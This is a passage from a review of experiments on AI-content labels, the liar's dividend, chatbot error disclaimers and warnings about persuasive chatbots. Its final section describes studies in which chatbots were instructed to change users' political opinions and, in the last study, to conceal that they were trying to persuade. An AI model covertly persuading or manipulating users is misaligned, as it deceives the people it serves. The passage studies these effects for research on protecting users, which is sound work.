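If half of all items are fake and half of those fakes are labelled, the chance that an unlabelled item is fake falls from 50% to 33%, so people should trust unlabelled items somewhat more. But they may trust them too much if they overestimate how many fakes are labelled. Someone who believes that 90% are labelled will put the chance at only 9%. This mistake matters less when fakes are rare. If 5% of items are fake, the true chance for an unlabelled item is 2.6%, and the same person will put it at 0.5%.

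Pawelczyk and colleagues used the first of these mixtures to test AI labels on images. In April 2025, they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts each, six with real photographs and six with images that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels. The others saw either an "AI-generated" or a "Misleading" label on three of the six AI images. Participants judged whether each pictured event had happened.

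Both labels made the labelled images seem less authentic, by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. Unlabelled images seemed more authentic by roughly 0.05 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. Labelling had reduced the share of fakes among unlabelled images from a half to a third, so a small gain was justified for those images as a group. The gain made people's judgements more accurate for real photographs but less accurate for unlabelled fakes. If it stays the same size however many fakes have labels, labelling more than about one fake in six lowers belief in fakes overall.

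Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in ratings of unlabelled headlines, but their results don't contradict this. In their second experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of labelled headlines by 0.11 points on a six-point scale. A fifth of that, about 0.02, is well within the range their data allow for unlabelled headlines (−0.04 to 0.11). *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. In a summary of *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), the German research institute CISPA says that participants relied heavily on whether a label was present and were more likely to believe unlabelled posts, even false ones.

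Labels can also lower trust in material close to the labelled item. Spearing and colleagues found that participants warned about the deepfake rated the voiceover introducing the witness as less reliable, although the warning was about the video. Each participant saw only one video, so the study did not test whether such doubt extends to the next post in a feed.

People also form their own views about where an image came from. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic. Among those who did, interest in the outlet's newsletter was about 10 percentage points lower, and they thought less of the outlet. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been more likely to suspect its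 photographs. Labels did little to correct the mistaken beliefs.

### How much detail a label should give

If people misread short labels, longer ones might help. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) compared no disclosure, a single line about the use of AI, and a paragraph that described what the AI had done, confirmed that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. They recruited 40 people and excluded six from the analysis because they hadn't noticed or read a disclosure. The other 34 read four articles without disclosures, then eight with either one-line disclosures (16 people) or detailed ones (18 people).

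Trust in political articles hardly differed between the three conditions. For lifestyle articles, the average trust score out of 15 was 9.9 without a disclosure, 10.2 with one line and 9.2 with the detailed version. Half the participants said they would subscribe to the fictional news outlet after the session without disclosures, but only 4 of the 18 said so after reading detailed disclosures on articles that AI had largely written.

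Participants could also spend a token to see an article's source. They did so for 31% of articles with no disclosure, 42% with a one-line disclosure and 46% with a detailed one. More checking would be a good response to uncertainty, but the labels may have had little to do with this increase. The session without disclosures always came first, and participants believed their tokens were limited, so they had a reason to save them for later. Eight people said they had spent a token because they had reached the last article. Curiosity about the topic was a more common reason than trust.

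The study had no deliberately false articles, so the lower trust in lifestyle articles can't count as better calibration. That lower trust is also hard to reconcile with Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, where explaining that a journalist had done most of the work removed the label's effect. Perhaps detail helps trust when readers learn that AI did less than they had assumed, and hurts it when they learn of tasks they hadn't thought of, such as suggesting fact-checks. Altay and Gilardi had about 3,000 participants and this study had 34, so their result deserves more weight. Even so, 22 of the 34 said they preferred the detailed disclosure, and most of those who preferred one line wanted a way to open the details.

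## What doubt does outside the survey: politicians' denials and newspaper readers

Doubt about what is real can affect more than how people rate headlines and pictures. It may help a politician disown a genuine recording, but also send readers back to a newspaper they trust. Researchers have studied the first possibility with invented denials of real scandals and the second with readers of a German daily.

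### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) named the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*. If a genuine recording shows a politician doing something disgraceful, the politician can claim it is a deepfake. The politician gains more from this claim as people learn about deepfakes, because it becomes more believable. The claim also gives an excuse to supporters who would rather not believe the recording. Chesney and Citron conclude that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes", which would mean that even accurate, well-meant warnings help liars.

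Politicians do dismiss real recordings as fake. In September 2025, a reporter asked President Donald Trump about a video in which someone threw a bag out of a White House window. Trump said it was probably AI-generated, although White House officials had already told the press that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. The tactic is older than today's AI tools. In 2017, the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of himself making derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were real. These cases suggest that politicians expect the denial to help, but they don't show whether it does or whether warnings about deepfakes make it more effective.

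### Denying a real scandal

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether such denials work in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of an offensive or embarrassing remark that a politician had really made. To avoid influencing real elections, the researchers chose politicians who neither held nor were seeking office: Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, and Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin.

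Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds, and others read a transcript. They then saw either no response from the politician or a denial written by the researchers. One denial stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days. The other blamed political opponents, to rally supporters. Both denials called the story false and misleading if it was written, or a deepfake if it was a video. Participants then said whether they would support the politician, defend him, vote for him and donate to him.

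The first experiment and its repeat in 2022 compared text with video. The table shows how much each denial raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations. A dash means no statistically significant change.

| | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial stressing uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Denial blaming opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | – | 0.14 |

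Across the four experiments that compared denial with silence, denying a written story produced average gains of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read only the story said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Denials helped even among people from the other party.

Much of this gain consisted of people suspending judgement. In the last experiment, according to the supporting material for *The Liar's Dividend*, the denial stressing uncertainty lowered the share of independents who would not support the politician from 53% to 35%. The share who neither agreed nor disagreed rose from 31% to 44%, and the share who would support him rose only from 16% to 21%. That may be enough for a politician in trouble, who needs to reduce opposition more than to gain new supporters.

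The evidence that denials made people disbelieve the scandal is mixed. Earlier experiments found no significant effect, but they asked about "the story", which could mean either the remark or the denial. The last experiment asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Without a denial, 44% believed he had, compared with 36% after one denial and 35% after the other. Denials did not lower trust in the media compared with silence in any experiment, though trust was already low, at 23% to 33% among people who saw no denial.

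Every scandal in these experiments was real, so they show only how often denials lead people to reject true stories. Measuring discrimination (d') would also require false scandals that politicians honestly deny. Schiff and colleagues point out that if denials can't discredit a real video, they may not help an innocent politician disown a deepfake either.

### Do warnings increase the dividend?

Schiff and colleagues randomly assigned the scandal, its format and the politician's response, but they did not vary warnings. Participants came to the survey with whatever they already knew about fakes. The experiments therefore show that a false denial can benefit a politician, but they don't show that public warnings increase that benefit.

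One of the five experiments raises the possibility that awareness of misinformation contributes little to the dividend. It compared the denial stressing uncertainty, in which the politician claimed misinformation, with a plain denial and an apology. Claiming misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising and 0.06 more than the plain denial, but the second difference was not significant. Much of the dividend may come from simply denying the scandal, which politicians did long before deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues reply that plain denials may themselves work better now that people expect misinformation, but their data can't settle this.

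Other evidence is mixed. Between the first experiment and its repeat, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and blaming opponents began to work against video. This fits the idea that awareness helps liars. But the repeat took place just after an election and used a different survey platform. And the denial that stressed uncertainty, which relies most directly on doubt about what is real, still failed against video. In the supporting material, people who said a denial had increased their support were more worried about fake news than those who said it had not. Yet among people from the other party, blaming opponents worked better on those who knew less about deepfakes. The experiments did not assign worry or knowledge at random, so neither pattern shows cause and effect.

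The link from warnings to the dividend is therefore inferred from separate findings. In the experiment by Ternovski and colleagues, a bare warning made viewers doubt the real clip of Mitt Romney, and a denial can win support after a written report. To test the link directly, researchers would have to randomly assign both the warning and the denial, then check whether the denial won more support among people who had been warned. Deepfake warnings should matter most for video, where Schiff and colleagues found that denials won support in only one of four comparisons. That is reassuring, but their last video test was in 2022, before convincing AI video became widely available, and it involved minor scandals of retired politicians.

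A trusted third party may be able to cancel the dividend. In one experiment, some participants read the denial stressing uncertainty and then a statement from a non-partisan fact-checker confirming that the politician had made the remark. Compared with silence, support was 0.08 standard deviations higher after the denial alone, but no higher when people had also read the fact-check. This evidence is weak because the 0.08 gain was only borderline significant. Outside an experiment, people would have to seek out the fact-check, and fewer than 2% of these participants clicked on links about spotting fakes at the end of the survey.

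### A quiz for newspaper readers

Readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, already have a source they trust for checking things. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) asked what these readers do when they discover how hard it is to recognise a fake.

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people took a quiz after the newspaper invited subscribers by email and some website visitors through a pop-up. Half of them, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated image. For each pair, they had to say whether the left picture, the right one, both or neither came from AI. The control group saw pairs of real photographs and named the countries where they were taken. On average, people got 28% of the AI questions right, little better than the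 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The control group got 88% of the geography questions right.

The AI quiz increased concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and reduced trust in all six outlets and platforms in the survey, including the newspaper that had sent it.

| | Average trust out of 3, control group | Fall in points | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
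| SZ | 2.91 | 0.019 | 0.06 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | 0.049 | 0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | 0.047 | 0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| X | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.06 |

On a combined index, trust fell by about 0.09 standard deviations. For SZ, the fall was equivalent to about 2 readers in 100 lowering their rating by one point. *Bild* and Instagram lost more points than SZ, so the gap between SZ and these less trusted sources widened slightly. But measured in standard deviations, trust fell by similar amounts for trusted and distrusted sources, and nearly everyone gave SZ the top rating, so the wider gap is poor evidence that readers became better at telling good sources from bad.

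The researchers also tracked about 6,000 participants' visits to SZ's pages. In the three days after the quiz, those who had taken the AI version made 0.11 more visits a day than the control group, a gain of about 2.5% on an average of 4.7. The gain shrank steadily and was no longer significant after the first five days.

The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 4.1% of the control group had stopped subscribing, compared with 2.9% of the AI group, a difference of 1.2 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 2.1). The AI group's rate was nearly a third lower, but the difference amounts to only about 37 people. Campante and colleagues estimate that the same improvement across the newspaper's subscribers would be worth €456,000 a year. SZ therefore has a commercial interest in such warnings, and one of the four researchers works there.

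The short quiz reduced cancellations for months, which is odd because its effect on visits faded within weeks. Perhaps a few people who were about to cancel decided to stay. The change in attitudes does not seem to have lasted. In a follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026, the researchers found no effect on concern or on trust in any outlet.

### Less trust, more use

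Campante and colleagues use a model to explain how trust in an outlet can fall while its use rises. In the model, readers want accurate information and every outlet makes some errors, measured by their variance. AI fakes add Δ to the variance of an outlet that can't check pictures and sources, but only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1, to that of an outlet that can. The second outlet's reporting still gets worse, so readers have reason to trust it less. If its rivals get worse much faster, readers also have reason to use it more.

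Suppose a good newspaper has an error variance of 1, its rival has 4, and readers choose by comparing the two. If fakes add 2 to both, the variances become 3 and 6, and the newspaper falls from four times as precise as its rival to twice as precise. If the newspaper can keep out 90% of the added error, the variances become 1.2 and 6, making it five times as precise. With these invented figures, the newspaper's advantage grows only if it lets through less than a quarter of the added error. A newspaper that can't check much better than its rivals would lose readers as fakes spread.

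The model fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test its central step. The researchers tracked visits only to SZ, so they could not see whether readers had turned away from less reliable sources. They did rule out some simpler explanations. The gain in visits remained when they excluded visits to surveys, it did not come through social media, and readers did not click on more articles about AI. Still, readers may see a newspaper that warns them about fakes as more conscientious, which could keep them subscribed even if they never compared it with other outlets.

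For these readers, visiting the newspaper more would be a sensible response to learning that they can't recognise fakes. People who say they distrust an AI may likewise still rely on it. A trust rating alone would have suggested that the quiz had harmed the newspaper. However, the researchers did not test whether the extra visits helped anyone tell true from false, and the results are group averages, so those who lost trust and those who visited more may have been different people.

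In *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, an article for a publishers' trade body, Price (2025) stresses that the gains were largest among readers who struggled with the quiz. Campante and colleagues report that these readers made 0.12 more visits a day than the control group, compared with 0.02 more for those who found it easier. But the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and Campante and colleagues caution that they did not assign difficulty at random.

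### Are subscribers like the public?

Of the people who took the quiz, 94% already subscribed to SZ, and nearly half were 60 or older. They had also chosen to take a newspaper's quiz. SZ is centre-left, according to beSpacific's report on the experiment, *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. The 1,004 non-subscribers were too few to show reliably whether their trust fell by the same amount. Someone who trusts no newspaper has nowhere comparable to turn when doubt increases, and most of the Americans in Schiff and colleagues' experiments did not say they trusted the media.

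Campante (2025), in *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, preregistered a comparison of SZ's heavy and light readers without predicting which group would respond more. The quiz raised concern about misinformation equally in both groups. Heavy readers, who averaged 11.5 visits a day, then made 0.26 more visits a day. Light readers, who averaged one visit every three days, showed no gain. Doubt may bring back only people who already have a strong habit of reading the paper. But a 2.5% gain among light readers would be less than 0.01 visits a day, far too small for the experiment to detect.

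Many people outside this readership say they look to established media for help. heise online's *Europeans* describes a Vodafone Institute survey in which 12,086 eligible voters saw traditional media, AI detectors and state regulation as the best protection against AI fakes, and rated their own media literacy as less effective. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people will read or pay for, though. Even among SZ's readers, the quiz did not change how much people said they would pay.

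The experiment with British adults by Adena and colleagues suggests when doubt may instead hurt a news outlet. Replacing a real photograph with an AI image hardly changed average interest in the outlet's newsletter. The people who thought less of the outlet doubted its own picture, whereas the SZ quiz raised doubt about images in general. A newspaper may benefit from general doubt only while readers don't extend it to the paper's own pictures.

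SZ has since tried teaching readers as well as warning them. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), the registration of a second experiment, describes a plan to divide about 150,000 people on its mailing list into three groups. One would get an article and quiz on spotting AI-generated videos, another a different story, and the third no email. The experiment ended in October 2025. Its registered outcomes are browsing and subscriptions, so even a clear gain in both would not show whether the lesson made readers better judges of video or only more attached to the newspaper.

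## Telling users that chatbots make mistakes

Chatbot users see the warning on the same screen as the answers they came for, whereas newspaper readers who learn that they can't recognise fake pictures can turn to a source they trust. OpenAI's ChatGPT has displayed the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Although this notice appears beside every answer, it is a general warning rather than a label on a particular answer.

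In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on whether people notice when a chatbot gives them plausible but false information, and concluded that general warnings had the "weakest and most mixed effects". They separate reliance from two earlier steps that a warning might prompt: scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it against another source). A user can check an answer without finding the error, or reject it without checking.

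All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. So when a warning fails to change reliance, we usually can't tell whether people ignored it or doubted the answer but couldn't check it. The review also omits one of the most encouraging experiments on such warnings.

### Fabricated answers from GPT-3.5

For that experiment, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, to answer general-knowledge questions truthfully and then write two false versions of each answer, one with a subtle "minor" fabrication and one with a glaring "major" one. One major fabrication changed "white" to "a brilliant shade of neon green" and mentioned a secret kept by space agencies.

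Each of 419 Americans rated 18 answers, six of each kind, on a scale from 1 ("Completely inaccurate") to 5 ("Completely accurate"). About half saw this notice with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of genuine answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average rating of minor fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
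| Average rating of major fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Minor fabrications recognised as inaccurate | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major fabrications recognised as inaccurate | 48.4% | 57.4% |

The warning lowered belief in both kinds of fabrication without significantly changing belief in genuine answers. Genuine answers were rated one point below the maximum on average, so general suspicion could easily have lowered that rating. If people also rejected the same share of genuine answers with or without the warning, d' rose by about 0.2, a small but real improvement in telling genuine answers from fabricated ones.

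However, two thirds of the answers were false, far more than chatbot users normally see. The published statistics are also consistent with a fall of about 0.08 points in the rating of genuine answers, which would outweigh the benefit for someone whose chatbot is right 95% of the time. The warning did not make people less willing to like or share the fabrications, though they clicked "dislike" on them more often.

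This result is now out of date. Nahar and colleagues expected it to hold for newer models, partly because earlier research had found that larger versions of GPT-2 wrote only slightly more believable fake news than smaller ones. Models have since improved far more than that comparison suggested, and few of their errors are likely to be glaring. Nahar and colleagues point out that a warning can make people try harder, but that helps only those who know enough to recognise the error.

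### The standard ChatGPT notice

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's own notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not see it.

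The experiment is weaker evidence that the notice failed than the paper's title suggests. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have roughly halved the odds that students changed a diagnosis, or more than doubled them. The researchers also wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so neither following nor rejecting the advice was a mistake. The experiment therefore measured how readily students followed ChatGPT, not whether they could tell its good advice from bad.

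These students also gave the advice only half the weight that people typically gave an adviser in earlier research (0.15 compared with 0.30, where 1 means adopting the advice completely). Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly lower it. If so, a more effective warning might only have increased underreliance. The notice may have had a more useful effect on students who kept their diagnosis. Of those who saw it, 60% explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others, though this difference fell just short of significance.

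*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the notice on misleading text. In the first experiment, with 603 Americans, most participants read a one-sided article that ChatGPT had written in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some saw the standard notice after the article. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and make false claims.

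The article made people more likely to agree with its claims, such as that lower taxes for companies and high earners would benefit all of society. The notice did not reduce this effect or significantly lower trust in AI-generated information. The longer passage did lower trust, but people agreed with the article's claims about as much whether or not they had read the passage.

The second experiment, with 620 people, leaves more doubt about this separation. It used a 301-word passage and an article containing invented experts and statistics. The passage again lowered trust in AI, and this time agreement with the article's claims also fell, by a not quite significant 0.25 standard deviations. Agreement fell significantly, by 0.36 standard deviations, among people given a correction, which stated that the article's evidence was largely wrong and summarised criticisms of the theory. But the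 effects of the passage and the correction did not differ significantly. Only people who received both were statistically indistinguishable from a control group that had not read the article.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who distrusted AI may still have known too little economics to see what was wrong with its arguments. The correction supplied some of that knowledge. They also acknowledge that they could not measure the downside of doubt, because no participant saw an accurate AI-written article on the subject. Their measure of influence also has a weakness, since a person may support lower taxes for reasons unrelated to the article.

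*Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments in which the type of disclaimer made no difference to how people perceived AI-generated scientific texts. Telling readers about AI's limitations instead of its strengths did not make the texts seem less credible.

### Law-school questions and jars of beans

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a notice on both right and wrong advice. Their 400 American participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice written with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then answered again. A correct answer earned a small bonus. The advice came in one of four forms:

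- **Plain advice.** The model recommended an answer and explained it.
- **Disclaimer.** The same advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- **Highlighting.** Red and pink marked the words that the model had been least certain of when generating them.
- **Implicit answer.** The advice gave the reasoning but left participants to work out the recommended answer.

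The table gives the LSAT results for only the cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The values of d' and c are calculated from the percentages, counting the rejection of wrong advice as a hit. The last column applies the same percentages to a case where 90 of 100 such pieces of advice are right.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | d' | c | Right decisions out of 100 |
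|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | 0.28 | about 64 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | 0.20 | about 70 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | −0.13 | about 53 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | −0.06 | about 59 |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow less of the correct advice, though neither drop was statistically significant. If the drops are real, both methods would leave users worse off than plain advice when most of the advice is correct, even though they looked mildly helpful in an experiment where about half of it was wrong.

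The disclaimer was the only method that significantly improved Bo and colleagues' main measure, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62. d', a measure of how well participants distinguished right advice from wrong, also rose, so the improvement was not just a result of following less advice of both kinds. Participants who saw the disclaimer did not rate the advice as significantly less accurate. On these LSAT questions, the disclaimer seems to have changed behaviour more readily than awareness, although Blanchard and colleagues write in their notes on the experiment that it shows the opposite.

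Underreliance increased in the bean-jar task. With plain advice, people moved their estimates at least slightly towards good advice 91% of the time, compared with 67% with implicit answers. Implicit answers also led them to resist bad advice more often (43% of the time instead of 15%), but their ability to tell good advice from bad hardly changed (d' was 0.30 with plain advice and 0.26 with implicit answers). The implicit answers had made people less responsive to all advice, probably because they had to finish the calculation themselves. Highlighting reduced the share of people who adopted good advice in full from 47% to 30%.

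The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio or increase underreliance for the bean jars. Perhaps it worked better on the LSAT questions because people could check the advice by rereading the question, but could not practically count the beans in a photographed jar. The LSAT result needs repeating, because it rests on two questions and would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

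Participants saw the disclaimer at most four times in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that it might become less effective over longer use because of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. They suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely.

### Telling users where a system fails

A notice that appears with every answer does not help users tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of which cite court cases. Ten of the 100 are wrong, including 7 of the 20 that cite cases. If the notice appears with all 100 answers, an answer with a notice has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as an answer picked at random. If it appears only with the 20 answers that cite cases, those answers have a 35% chance of being wrong, and the rest have about a 4% chance.

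This difference matters most to users with limited time. A user who can check 20 answers will check an average of 2 wrong ones if they choose at random, but 7 if they choose the answers with a notice. They also have good reason to trust the other 80 more than before, so a well-placed warning can reduce both overreliance and underreliance.

Newcomers can still learn from a notice on every answer that the system makes mistakes, and the notice can prompt people to use knowledge they already have. That may be why warnings helped people who could recognise an absurd claim or reread a logic question, but did little for readers without a strong grasp of economics. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly by showing one group the notice on every answer and another group the same notice only on risky answers.

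*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) came closest to testing a warning shown only where the AI is especially error-prone. Its 225 participants sorted 30 items in one of three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some had help from an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate, and some had the same help plus descriptions of where it performed badly. The descriptions appeared on only 10 of the 30 items, drawn from two groups where the AI made far more errors than usual. Each description stated the AI's accuracy for that type of item.

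The descriptions improved accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes on items with a description, and they tended to rely on the AI more on items without one. This extra reliance was justified because the AI was more accurate on those items, whereas earlier experiments with labels found that people can trust unlabelled items too much. Ratings of trust in the AI did not change significantly.

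The benefit depended on whether people would have noticed the AI's failures anyway, and on whether they could find the right answer once they knew the AI was likely to be wrong. Each group had only 25 people. The AIs also chose from a fixed list of categories, whereas a chatbot can be asked an almost unlimited range of questions. Its developer would have to find the topics on which it often fails, and then update the descriptions whenever the model changed.

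Disclosing a weakness helps less if users can't tell when it applies. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment on skin lesions, people who learned that small changes to a photograph could mislead the AI still didn't know which predictions were wrong for that reason. The researchers tested how well people's trust in single predictions matched the AI's performance, using six measures of performance. Compared with an introduction that gave no examples, the disclosure significantly changed this match on only three of them.

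The introductions accounted for about 3% of the variation in this match, and the particular set of cases for about 31%. Examples of confident predictions and examples of unconfident ones did not differ in their effects. Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but they had little chance to learn because only the researchers knew the true diagnoses.

For chatbots, the warning could also vary from one answer to the next. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which users' estimates of a model's accuracy were closer to its real accuracy when its explanations reflected its internal confidence. The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested also used the model's uncertainty, but about individual words, and that uncertainty can be high simply because the same fact can be phrased in several ways. A signal that varies between answers is useful only if it tracks actual errors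 and people can understand it.

### Getting people to check

A user who knows which answers are doubtful still has to check them. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues asked 1,417 Germans which AI-generated search answers about the 2024 European elections they would verify. The researchers varied the disclaimer, the cited sources, the topic and whether the content was true. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. People were more likely to choose answers they already doubted.

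Highly credible sources reduced people's intention to verify answers. Knor and colleagues warn that a reassuring source could discourage scrutiny. But spending less time checking an answer with a better source may also be reasonable, if the source is real and supports the claim. Because the experiment measured intentions, it can't show how often people would have followed the link and found out whether the source met those conditions.

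*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations between April 2023 and October 2025, mostly with older models than today's. In about three quarters of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, and 28.7% of those replies asked for support or disputed the answer. Nearly a third of these checkable answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address.

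These figures don't show how often people verified an answer. The conversations would not show whether someone opened another website, and the saved records may lack links that users saw on screen. Asking "Are you sure?" counted as checking, although it only asks the same chatbot again. Biswas and Lin also did not record whether the questioned answers were wrong, so a higher rate of questioning would not necessarily mean better judgement.

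Making a chatbot's answers easier to check may work better than another reminder that they can be wrong. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar gave 477 people a supposed AI health assistant that supplied false information, such as a claim that ginger treats cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some versions of the assistant were more conversational than others. Each participant had either no way to check the information, an icon warning that it might be incorrect, an optional button for checking it, or a button they had to click before continuing.

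The more conversational assistant seemed more credible, even when its claims were absurd. Liao and Sundar attribute this to users being less inclined to see it as a machine incapable of subjective judgement. A chatbot's friendly manner may therefore make the notice beneath it less effective. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University news article about the experiment (McVerry, 2026), reports that the warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the information, which nearly half of those who had the option did.

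People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, so checking may not fully explain their lower trust. The group that had to click allows a fairer comparison, but the published summaries don't report its results separately. The experiment also included no correct answers, so it didn't test whether checking raises trust when an answer is right, as it should.

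## Warning users that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them

A notice that a chatbot makes mistakes does little to protect users from one with a hidden aim, because everything it says may be accurate. In 2026, several teams tested warnings about a chatbot's motives instead of its errors. Some of these warnings cut the chatbot's influence by about half or more, a larger and more consistent effect than error disclaimers have had.

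Most of these researchers explain the effect by persuasion knowledge, a person's awareness that someone is trying to influence them and how. The idea comes from a 1994 paper by Friestad and Wright on how consumers cope with persuasion. Someone who thinks a message is neutral advice may ask only whether it sounds right. Once she realises it is meant to change her mind, she may also ask why the speaker chose these points and how the other side would reply. A warning should therefore weaken persuasion if it reveals a motive she had missed, and do little if she had already noticed it.

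In principle, persuasion knowledge could lead to either calibrated trust or blanket distrust. A reader who looks for omissions may find them in a slanted argument but not in a fair one, and so believe only the fair one. Or she may discount everything said by a speaker with a motive, even though such speakers are often right.

### A short general warning

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political issue, talked with a chatbot instructed to change it, and then gave their opinion again. Before the conversation, some read a 57-word warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models "may present information in a biased or selective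 way".

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with xAI's Grok 4.5. A third group in this experiment read the general warning and also learned which side the chatbot was instructed to take. The chatbot argued against each participant's initial opinion. If that opinion was near the middle of the scale, the chatbot's side was chosen at random.

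The table shows how much less people moved towards the chatbot's position after a warning, in points on a 100-point scale.

| | Reduction in attitude change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| 15 issues, general warning | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| 15 issues, general warning plus the chatbot's side | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |
| Both experiments combined | 2.06 | 0.73 to 3.40 |

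Orchinik and Rand also expressed each reduction as a percentage of the attitude change among people who saw no warning. On this measure, the warnings cut persuasion by 48.1% overall (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%), and the general warning alone cut it by 45.9%. However, the combined reduction of 2.06 points is only about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people without a warning moved on average. The percentage and point averages weight the experiments differently, so they need not agree, but the true reduction may be well below half on issues where the chatbot was most persuasive.

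Telling people which side the chatbot would take added almost nothing to the general warning. Perhaps people who expect a one-sided argument can tell within a message or two which side the chatbot is arguing for. This would help governments and newsrooms, which can issue only a general warning because they can't know what instructions each chatbot has received.

The warnings did not significantly lower trust in generative AI as a whole (an estimated change of −0.83 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from −2.35 to 0.69). Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. But the interval includes a fall slightly larger than the warnings' combined effect on attitudes, so a small loss of trust is still possible. Even someone whose general trust hasn't changed may still resist a chatbot that is right.

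If the warning had sharpened people's judgement, it might have weakened emotional appeals more than factual ones. Orchinik and Rand found that its effect did not vary significantly across topics and strategies, but they did not design this test to compare emotional and factual appeals, and it could have missed a moderate difference.

### Disclosing the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a label saying what the system is with a disclosure of what it is trying to do. They ran the experiment in late July 2026, just before Article 50's requirement to tell people they are dealing with an AI took effect. Each of the 1,500 UK participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

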